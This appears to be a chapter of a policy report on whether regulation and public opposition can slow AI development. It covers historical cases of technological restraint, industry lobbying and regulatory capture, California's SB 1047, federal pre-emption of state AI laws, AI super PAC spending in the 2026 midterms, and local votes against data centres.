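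Governments acted faster on harm that people could picture. They acted within two years of the ozone hole's discovery, but smoking's harm was harder to see because lung cancer appears decades after a person starts. AI has visibly harmed particular people, but nothing like the ozone hole has yet made the catastrophe that some researchers fear visible. AI Impacts thinks that such "warning shots" shape opinion for decades, and that the public's response is hard to predict. It also points out that one extra nuclear plant adds a limited amount of risk, while a single very powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If so, a policy that waits for visible harm could come too late.

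None of the successful restrictions took away a major weapon, and the rules usually exempted armed forces that wanted the restricted technology. The 1973 ban applied to civil aircraft, so military jets could still fly supersonically over land, and the US Navy kept building nuclear submarines after utilities stopped ordering reactors. AI has obvious military uses, so a rule with a military exemption is more likely than a complete halt. Rivalry between countries makes a complete halt harder still, so Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic rules than international ones.

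Liability hardly affected CFCs or leaded petrol, and most of the fall in smoking came before the 1998 settlement. Congress limited nuclear companies' liability in 1957 to encourage them to build plants. Liability payments might matter more for AI if they came early, but they would have to be much larger than those so far. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied from pirate libraries, about eight days of its revenue at the rate it reached a year later.

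AI therefore has few leading producers and, for some rules, a workable substitute. But it clearly has more military value than CFCs did, which makes it harder to limit. These conditions favour a limit on new frontier models over a ban on AI in general, but three industries are too few to tell how much each condition matters.

### Can history show that restraint works?

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies that she thinks people slowed out of concern for safety or ethics. One is a vaccine against strep A bacteria. Grace says that American regulators barred human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed 500,000 people a year. She also observes that, without any agreement between them, countries have largely avoided genetically modifying humans, although doing so might have given them an advantage. Technologies can also be delayed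 for years when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

AI Impacts, which Grace co-founded, studied three cases in depth: nuclear power, vaccine trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. It estimates that such cooling could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, at about a thousandth of that amount in costs. Opposition from climate scientists and campaigners has prevented most experiments. But after the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on discussing geoengineering, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years. A norm that depends on a few respected people can end quickly when one of them changes position.

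Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has collected many more examples. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) presents some, including nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet computer network and radiological weapons. Some delays had surprisingly weak causes. For example, English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas has put the full collection at about 160 candidates, but says many need much more analysis.

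Critics can object that these researchers chose cases in which restraint succeeded. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* explicitly looks for actors who gave up a valuable technology because of harm to others. Such a list can show that restraint is possible but not that it is common. Barnett and colleagues choose cases in which restraint failed: Catholic monarchies could not control the printing press, British machine designs reached other countries despite an export ban, and American limits on strong encryption collapsed within five years.

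Maas replies that people forget the weapons that states planned but never built, so restraint looks rarer than it was. Both biases are plausible, and we can't tell from either list which is larger. A better study would take every technology that experts considered dangerous in, say, 1970, and count those that governments restrained over the next 50 years. The choice of year would matter. Sharpe points out that many agreements on dangerous technologies date from between 1963 and 1975. The American rules on lead and supersonic flight came at the end of that period, when business was also losing many other political fights.

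It is also hard to know what would have happened without the restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but electric cars also had a short range, and drivers wanted to tour the countryside. The ban on supersonic flight over land allows a better test, because such flights remained legal over the ocean. Only British Airways and Air France ever bought Concorde, which suggests that cost would have kept supersonic planes rare over land too.

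Cost and concern are often hard to separate. AI Impacts' main doubt about its own cases is whether anyone could have profited from the benefits that society gave up. A vaccine released a month earlier, for example, might have been worth billions to the public without earning its maker much more. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs among its uninvestigated examples, but they fit the project's definition badly because DuPont expected to profit from the ban.

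Companies already capture a great deal of AI's value. Jeffrey Heninger's essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that regulation could halt AI as it halted nuclear power, but a reader objected in the comments that a developer can train and release a model within a year and will probably break even a few years after that. A reactor takes far longer to pay for itself. Maas accepts much of this, noting that abandoned technologies often had a single owner, an uncertain payoff or no profitable uses along the way. AI has many owners and many paying customers.

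A complete ban on AI is unlikely because AI is useful for so many tasks, but governments can still restrict particular uses. They started this way with CFCs, banning them in spray cans but not in refrigerators. Total CFC production then recovered because the permitted uses grew. A ban on AI in hiring or policing could likewise succeed while developers kept building stronger models with money earned from other uses.

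## How does the industry influence AI law?

Governments can restrict particular uses of AI, or the training of stronger models, but they write the rules with help from the companies they want to restrict. Some of that help is useful, because officials need to know whether a rule can work in practice. The companies' influence becomes regulatory capture when the rules serve the industry instead of the public.

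### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler set out the standard theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry seeks out regulation, which is usually "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A company can ask the state for subsidies, fixed prices, or rules that keep out new rivals and substitute products. Stigler tested this theory on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Railways wanted lower limits than farmers did. The limits were higher where farmers owned many lorries, and where railways carried freight over long distances and were therefore less threatened by road competition.

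Such results show that laws follow interests, but they don't show that the public was worse off. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Under their test, anyone who alleges capture must say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry intended and caused the move. Few accusations of capture in AI policy meet this test, partly because people disagree about what the public interest requires.

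Opponents of regulation also use the theory. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that large technology companies would shape any new AI statute to suit themselves, so courts should rely on existing law about fraud, contracts and harm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could also influence an AI regulator to protect their incomes. It also states that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors.

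In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a federal agency that would license AI developers. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) compares him to the railway owners who helped write laws that favoured established companies. But Altman also told the senators that new rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source researchers, which makes it less likely that he was seeking protection from them.

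A larger gap in Dickinson's argument is that an industry can also gain from having no rules, so a decision to pass no law may itself result from capture.

### Five routes

Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024) interviewed 17 specialists in American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, the best-known study of regulatory capture in AI policy. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Fifteen said companies influence which problems get attention, 13 mentioned lobbying and similar advocacy, 10 influence over academics, and 9 control of information. Seventeen interviews can show what informed people believe, but they cannot establish how often any of these methods works.

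Lobbying is the easiest form of influence to measure. According to OpenSecrets, which compiles federal disclosures, 648 companies lobbied the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023. OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million, roughly 0.05 per cent of its 2024 revenue, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying across all issues, not only AI. These figures exclude advertising, election spending and lobbying of state governments.

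Money also has less influence on policy than many critics assume. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that the richer side had only a weak advantage. Existing policy usually survived, whoever defended it. This favours an industry that has few rules to obey. A new federal law needs the support of both chambers of Congress and usually the president, so its opponents need to win over only one of the three.

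Officials also depend on companies for facts. Only the developer knows what its unreleased models can do and what its own tests found. A regulator who can't check the company's claims may accept its view of what is feasible, even without any lobbying. Governments can reduce this dependence by hiring engineers and testing models themselves.

Outside experts could help lawmakers, but many of them receive industry funding. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of AI academics at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received some from large technology companies. Such funding can change which questions researchers study, even if it doesn't change their conclusions.

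People move between government and the AI industry. In 2025 Sriram Krishnan left the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI, and Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the government's AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic. An official who hopes to work in the industry may avoid offending a future employer. But a government that never hired from the industry would understand it even less, and these moves don't show that anyone made a different decision because of them.

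Shaping how people describe the problem may be the industry's most important way of influencing AI law, and it is the hardest to measure. Senators who see AI as a race with China will consider different laws from senators who see it as a dangerous product.

### Do companies swamp regulators with evidence?

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for cases when companies gain an advantage by submitting more technical material than others can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of this idea on public comments, the written responses that American agencies invite before they make a rule. They found 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, from ten agencies, that had led to some government response. They kept 2,664 of the 13,698 comments after removing very short ones, mass campaigns and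 attached reports. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Trade associations cited about three times as many legal sources as individual companies did, so companies may leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture.

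Citations are a poor measure of influence, though. A company can describe its own unpublished test results without citing anything, and a regulator cannot get that information elsewhere. The study also did not compare the comments with the final rules. Earlier research, which Tran and colleagues review, is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and others found that businesses had more influence on final rules than other commenters. A later analysis of 854 federal rules found that when agencies referred to comments, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time.

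Tran and colleagues' figures show that universities cited their own research far more often than businesses did. Of the research universities cited, 40 per cent was their own, against 16 per cent for businesses. This contradicts the study's conclusion that businesses refer to their own research most often. When businesses did cite their own research, 64 per cent of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 per cent for universities.

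### What senators heard

Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* is a thematic analysis of 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses put forward three prominent ideas that senators largely accepted: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead its development.

Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but the numbers don't support "overwhelmingly". In one passage, Leach counts ten of sixteen participants as coming from industry, while the methods section and the appendix both give 21 witnesses. The appendix labels eight of the 21 only as technology industry. Adding three people with mixed labels, such as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, makes 11, and adding two who used to work in the industry makes 13. The industry's share was therefore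 between 38 and 62 per cent, depending on who is counted. The higher figure includes William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who had come to criticise the company. No witness listed in the appendix represented a trade union.

The study's best evidence concerns how qualifications get dropped from claims about AI. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

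The evidence that the industry persuaded senators that AI development is inevitable is weaker, because two senators voiced the idea before the industry's best-known statement of it. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, and Blumenthal said at the second that he didn't think a pause was "going to happen". William Dally, the Nvidia executive who also talked about a genie, testified only at the third. The senators may have picked up the idea from other industry figures or from the news. Leach does not count how often each idea came up or establish what the senators thought beforehand, so the study shows that they and the industry agreed, but not who persuaded whom.

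Blumenthal also drew a tougher conclusion than Leach suggests. He compared AI to a gold rush with too few law enforcers. In September 2023, he and Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license the most advanced models. Congress never passed the plan, but it shows that someone can think a pause is unrealistic and still want strict rules.

### Can belief in inevitability make itself true?

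A prediction can help bring about what it predicts. Suppose investors in a network of data centres will earn 20 per cent if enough of them join, and lose half their money if too few do. Joining makes sense only if the chance of success is above about 71 per cent. If everyone puts it at 60 per cent, nobody invests and the project fails. If a confident speech raises everyone's estimate to 80 per cent, they all invest and it succeeds. In both cases, the outcome seems to confirm what the investors believed.

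Vertesi and colleagues describe how promoters can move the date of a breakthrough forward or back without giving up the claim that it is coming. Risky spending begins to look necessary, and a local setback becomes a reason to invest more. Governments can adopt this belief too. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite research on policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable. According to that research, promises then attract investment, and investors' need for a return creates pressure to keep the promises. However, belief can only bring in money and can't make a method work.

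Legislators face a problem similar to that of investors. A serious bill takes years and makes enemies, so a senator who expects it to fail will work on something else, and the bill then fails for lack of supporters. If legislators shared the belief that nobody can slow AI, the result would therefore look much the same as if nobody could. The two cases are easiest to tell apart when legislators back a serious bill anyway.

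In *Confronting Tech Power* (2023), the AI Now Institute argued that nothing about AI is inevitable, and that its direction depends on a few companies' control over data, computing power and money. It therefore called for policy that reduces this control and requires companies to show that their products are safe, instead of waiting for the public to prove harm. Vertesi and colleagues also want critics to challenge the concentration of wealth and ownership directly, but they say that debates about safety, regulation and public participation can strengthen the industry. If so many forms of opposition can be counted as helping the industry, it is hard to say what evidence would show the theory to be wrong.

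Companies benefit from calling AI inevitable, but the claim could still be true. General Motors had its own reasons for wanting unleaded petrol, which was in fact safer. If companies were 95 per cent likely to call AI inevitable whether or not it was, their saying so would be no evidence either way, and a listener who had put the chance at 50 per cent should leave it there.

Leach sees a contradiction in companies that call AI unstoppable but warn that regulation would stifle it. The two claims are consistent if companies mean that AI will advance somewhere and that strict American rules would only affect where. That argument depends on what rival countries would do, which senators can investigate without relying on companies' claims.

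### California's SB 1047

The clearest fight over a particular safety law took place in California. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than a hundred trillion trillion computing operations. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from an attack on infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules.

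Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI said the federal government should make such rules, and warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. Wiener replied that leaving would not help them, because the law would apply to any company doing business in the state. Elon Musk supported the bill even though it would have applied to his company xAI, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked the governor to sign it. Opposition was not limited to people with money at stake, since academics were also divided: Bengio supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford feared it would discourage developers from releasing open models.

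Anthropic asked for amendments, and Wiener accepted several in August. He dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and limited fines to cases where harm had happened or was imminent. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain.

Whether those changes improved the bill depends on how well the threat of a later lawsuit makes companies careful. The threat should work for damage that a company can afford to pay for, but it works much less well for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company, because the owners lose nothing more after bankruptcy. SB 1047 was mainly about catastrophes, so the case for the original version was stronger than Anthropic acknowledged.

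Both chambers passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost, ignored whether they were used in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. This fits the theory of structural power well, since a governor whose state has that many AI companies has a lot to lose if they leave.

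Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month, so he was not simply doing what the industry wanted. But his stated objection to SB 1047 was probably not decisive either, because a year later he signed SB 53, a disclosure law that also singles out the largest developers. SB 53 does not require outside audits or reasonable care, the two requirements in SB 1047 that would have cost companies most.

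### The campaign to stop state laws

States have gone further than Congress, which has passed no general law on frontier AI. Many companies want Congress to use pre-emption, its power to override state law, so they can follow one set of rules instead of 50.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she had not known about the ban. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta backed the ban, according to the Financial Times. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, publicly opposed it as too blunt. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also opposed it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

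That margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. The vote was still a heavy defeat for some of the world's richest companies, and Mancur Olson's theory of organised groups helps to explain it. The companies faced organised opponents rather than a scattered public. Governors and attorneys general stood to lose powers, and child-safety groups already had staff and members. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's law against imitating musicians' voices, which mattered to the music business in Nashville. The companies also had a harder task than in California, where a single governor could give them what they wanted.

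Republicans looked for another way to pre-empt state AI laws through Congress that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" the same month (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Congress left pre-emption out of its annual defence bill, so Trump acted alone. On 11 December he ordered the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. He also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

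Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an executive order alone cannot do so, because it instructs federal officials and does not bind state legislatures. The administration has since tried to find the authority in existing law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement arguing that federal rules already override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC disputes that too.

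Colorado's experience suggests that lawsuits can help weaken an AI law even before a court rules. In 2024 the state passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI and the Justice Department sued. Before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a weaker one that relies on notifying people, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits don't fully explain the change, because Polis had voiced doubts when he signed the original law and legislators had already postponed it.

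Congress has looked for a compromise. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft that would have frozen some state laws for three years. States could still have regulated how people use AI, but not how companies build it, Broadband Breakfast (2026) reported. Critics said the draft protected too little, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

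Obernolte and Trahan returned in July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers to manage risks, report incidents and submit to independent audits, with duties varying by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). States could not add new duties for developers on audits, incident reports or transparency about risk. They would keep their general laws, protections for children and rules for people who use AI.

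The bill would also let a federal official issue emergency orders restricting a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, so the bill would limit who could slow AI this way.

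*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills had passed committee by mid-September, but none had reached a full House vote. The November elections changed the prospects for AI legislation. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January and that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election. Investors may have expected stricter rules, although shares can fall for many reasons.

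On 19 November Trahan proposed turning the federal standard from a ceiling into a minimum that states could exceed. If a federal law gave companies a week to report a serious incident, a ceiling would require every state to accept that deadline. Under Trahan's version, a state could require a report within three days but could not allow two weeks. Companies would then lose most of what they wanted from pre-emption, because they would still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

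Broadband Breakfast reported that, as of late November, no federal statute had overridden state AI laws and legislators were rewriting the leading bill to protect the stronger ones. Trump could veto the result, and the Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. While the two sides disagree, state laws remain in force unless a court strikes them down. Companies that want a single national rule may therefore have to accept a stricter one.

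## Can public opposition outweigh industry money?

Lobbyists do much of their work on questions that few voters follow. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that business gets its way largely for this reason, and that it loses much of its advantage once ordinary people care about an issue. The year 2026 is a fair test of his argument, because AI companies and their investors spent heavily on American elections just as local disputes over data centres became some of the angriest in the country.

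Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. In a hostile takeover, a buyer gains control of a company against its managers' wishes. Voters found the subject dull, so politicians had little to gain from mastering it. They relied on managers' expertise, and managers usually got the rules they wanted whichever party governed. Executive pay, by contrast, made people angry, so politicians could win votes by promising to limit it. Business can still win when voters are paying attention, but it then needs a party or a large part of the public on its side.

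This theory is easy to fit after the fact, because a big defeat for business attracts attention. A fair test needs an issue that people cared about before the result, such as data centres. If Culpepper is right, the industry should have lost on data centres, done better on technical rules for AI models, and kept its money out of contests where voters would notice it.

### What the AI committees bought

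Most of the money passed through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The $250 million in the title of *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) covers both industries. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of that to cryptocurrency, which leaves about $80 million for AI. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites White's tracker for a figure of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

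Two rival networks supplied most of the AI money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of it be spent on elections.

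The two sides spent similar amounts. In late October, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reported $29 million from pro-AI groups and $21 million from sceptical ones. Only $11 million of the sceptics' money supported candidates, so the count must omit the roughly $15 million that Public First spent on one candidate in New York. Adding it brings the sceptics' total to about $36 million. The pro-AI total was between $29 million and $37 million, depending on whether the $29 million already included Leading the Future's spending in the same race. Candidates who favoured regulation therefore had both money and public anger behind them, which makes it harder to credit voters alone for any success.

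The New York candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier developers. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary. Bores lost, even though the network spent less than its rival. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

White counts a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or leaning towards one party. Twelve such races had a result by the morning after the November election, and crypto and AI committees had backed the loser in nine of them. The committees had spent $74.7 million on losing campaigns, but about $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio's Senate race. White gives figures for each race, so the AI money can be counted separately.

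| Committee | What it wants | Competitive races | Spent on the winning side | Spent on the losing side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation | South Carolina Senate, North Carolina 1 | Nothing | $4.6 million |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Promotes AI, warns against regulation by the left | Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas Senate | Nothing | $2.1 million |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Colorado 8, Nebraska Senate, Alabama 2 | $0.9 million | $1.0 million |
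| Guardrails Alliance | Stronger regulation | North Carolina 1 | $0.6 million | Nothing |
| You Can Push Back | Mainly concerned with AI regulation | Colorado 8 | $1.0 million | Nothing |

These sums include the committees' primary spending on the same seats and total about $10 million, an eighth of all AI spending.

The groups that wanted light regulation lost every one of these races, but this is not clear evidence that voters rejected light regulation. Every losing candidate backed by the committees in the table was a Republican, and Democrats won both chambers of Congress that night. A committee that backs only Republicans in close races will do badly in any Democratic wave, whatever voters think of AI. Public First's candidate in Alabama, also a Republican, lost too. Other rich donors also did badly. Gioino (2026), in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’*,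 notes that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that two billionaires lost their own races.

South Carolina provides the best evidence that AI itself moved votes. Leading the Future's committees spent more than $4 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", built a website under that name, and won in a state that Republicans normally hold easily. But Andrews also promised to lower living costs, end a war and repair the health system, and Graham had been a senator only since July. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in several important races. Data Center Watch, a group that tracks local opposition, had found only limited evidence in its *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) that the issue consistently decides elections. Both could be right if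 data centres matter to voters in a few places and hardly at all in most.

### How the committees measure success

White reports that neither the crypto industry nor the AI industry admits to having lost. Fairshake, the crypto committee that served as a model for the AI ones, told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92 per cent. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, which is hardly better than chance. The AI committees also won every race that was safe for their side.

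Money spent on safe seats may still buy influence, though. A safe member of Congress may stay for decades and remember who helped. The threat of funding a challenger in the next primary also works in districts where the other party has no chance, and relatively few people vote in primaries. The committees' high success rates are weak evidence of power over voters, but their spending may have bought some goodwill among legislators.

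OpenAI's Sam Altman was less pleased, and said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

The committees' behaviour before the election supports Culpepper better than the results do. Sledge found that the two main networks put $50.7 million into the primaries, then cut back sharply as anger over data centres and jobs grew. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future, which had started with about $100 million, had just over $20 million left after the vote. It may be saving that for 2028, but a group that expected its money to win over angry voters would probably have spent more of it when control of Congress was at stake.

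### Votes on data centres

Voters went against the industry in 40 of the 41 local measures on data centres in the general election on 3 November, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026), which cites a Ballotpedia list of the measures. They favoured tighter control in 46 of the 47 measures decided that year up to 4 November. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that the industry's one victory in November was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that 77 per cent of voters across the measures rejected data-centre development. Digital Journal's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) describes the anger as crossing party lines.

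Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. People collect signatures where they expect to win, so the 40 victories don't mean that nearly every American town would vote the same way. But the choice of towns alone can't explain a majority as large as 77 per cent, which is close to Gallup's finding that seven in ten Americans oppose data centres in their own area.

Mancur Olson's theory usually helps explain why companies win, but it also suggests that the neighbours of a proposed site have an advantage, because they have a lot at stake and already know one another. Companies, meanwhile, have to win over hundreds of local councils. Aton (2026) points out in *Coming to a county near you* that this is much harder than lobbying a few statehouses.

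By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data centre construction. In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul launched the first statewide moratorium, which pauses new hyperscale data centres (the very large sites that the biggest cloud companies use) for a year. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, paused grid connections statewide and ordered an audit. Earlier in the year, Maine had come within one House vote of a statewide ban, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, and legislators had proposed moratoria in 14 states.

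Many of these pauses are weaker than they sound. Boise, Idaho, banned new "mega data centers" a week after the election, but had no applications for one. Independence County, Arkansas, imposed a moratorium that lasts through 2031, but nobody had proposed a project there either. The council in Memphis, Tennessee, split 6 to 6 on an 18-month pause and then passed a 135-day one.

Officials mostly use the time to write rules on zoning, water, noise and electricity. Culpepper's theory gives opponents a reason to worry about this stage. Residents fill public meetings when there is a vote on whether to allow a data centre, but few will read a draft standard for backup generators. The companies' engineers will read it, so the industry could get rules that suit it even after losing the vote.

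### How much construction opposition stopped

As a rough measure of what the industry plans to build, Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* counts 3,146 American data-centre projects due to start construction between 2026 and 2030, worth about $3 trillion. Counts of what opponents have stopped differ widely, partly because some include delays. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives the highest estimate of cancellations. The second-quarter figures come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The latest figures are from the climate company Relae, reported in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

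| Who counted | Period in 2026 | What they counted | Projects | Value | Share of $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion | 4% |
| Data Center Watch | April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | 2% |
| Relae | July to September | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion | 2% |
| Heatmap | January to September | Cancelled | Not given | At least $260 billion | 9% |

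According to Heatmap's figures, nine months of cancellations removed about 9 per cent of five years' planned construction. Opponents are contesting projects worth roughly $1 trillion more, and developers or governments have cancelled about half of the projects that met local opposition this year. If half of the contested $1 trillion were cancelled, the planned construction would lose another 17 per cent of its original total.

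These shares could be too low, because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their cost. They could also be too high, because a developer looking for one site may apply in several towns. If three of them refuse, the count includes three cancelled projects, although the developer meant to build only one data centre. Comparing the $260 billion with the more than $800 billion that large technology companies expect to invest this year would also be misleading, because developers would have spent the $260 billion over several years.

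Delays are even harder to attribute to opposition. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported in July that as much as half of the year's new capacity could be late. A project that faces protests may also be waiting for equipment or a grid connection, which would have delayed it anyway.

When a site is cancelled, the developer may still build the data centre elsewhere. Of Relae's 16 projects, local governments stopped 11, seven by refusing permission and four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Officials in some towns expect developers to move on to other sites. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, passed a six-month moratorium after developers approached the towns around it.

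Uko (2026) reports in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* that total investment was still rising in September. Developers have therefore probably replaced many of the lost sites, though how many is uncertain. Some may also have made a project smaller to get it approved, which a count of cancellations would miss.

Even a permanent loss would delay AI less than the sums suggest. Suppose the country's computing capacity grows by 40 per cent a year and opposition permanently removes 9 per cent of it. Capacity would then reach any given level about three months late. With a loss of 17 per cent, the delay would be between six and seven months. If chips are scarcer than sites, the delay would be shorter, because a developer that loses a site can install the same chips elsewhere.

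Local opposition could affect large training runs more than this average suggests, because those runs need the very large sites that New York has paused. But a developer that is short of computing power can keep training new models and serve fewer customers. Whether local opposition slows the frontier therefore depends partly on whether developers choose to cut back on training or on serving customers.

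### What people say about slowing AI

Rouhandeh cites a CNN poll from September 2026 in which more than 75 per cent of Americans had fears or concerns about AI's growth. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports a smaller majority against local data centers than Gallup found. But people who worry about AI or oppose a nearby data center don't necessarily want slower development, and fewer polls have asked about that directly.

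In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. The question included data security, which almost everyone wants, and omitted the possibility that a rival country might get ahead. The result therefore shows that people will accept slower development to get something they value, but not that they want slower development for its own sake.

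The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI, either until it is proven safe and controllable or permanently. Many respondents may think such AI is far away, which would make it easy to oppose.

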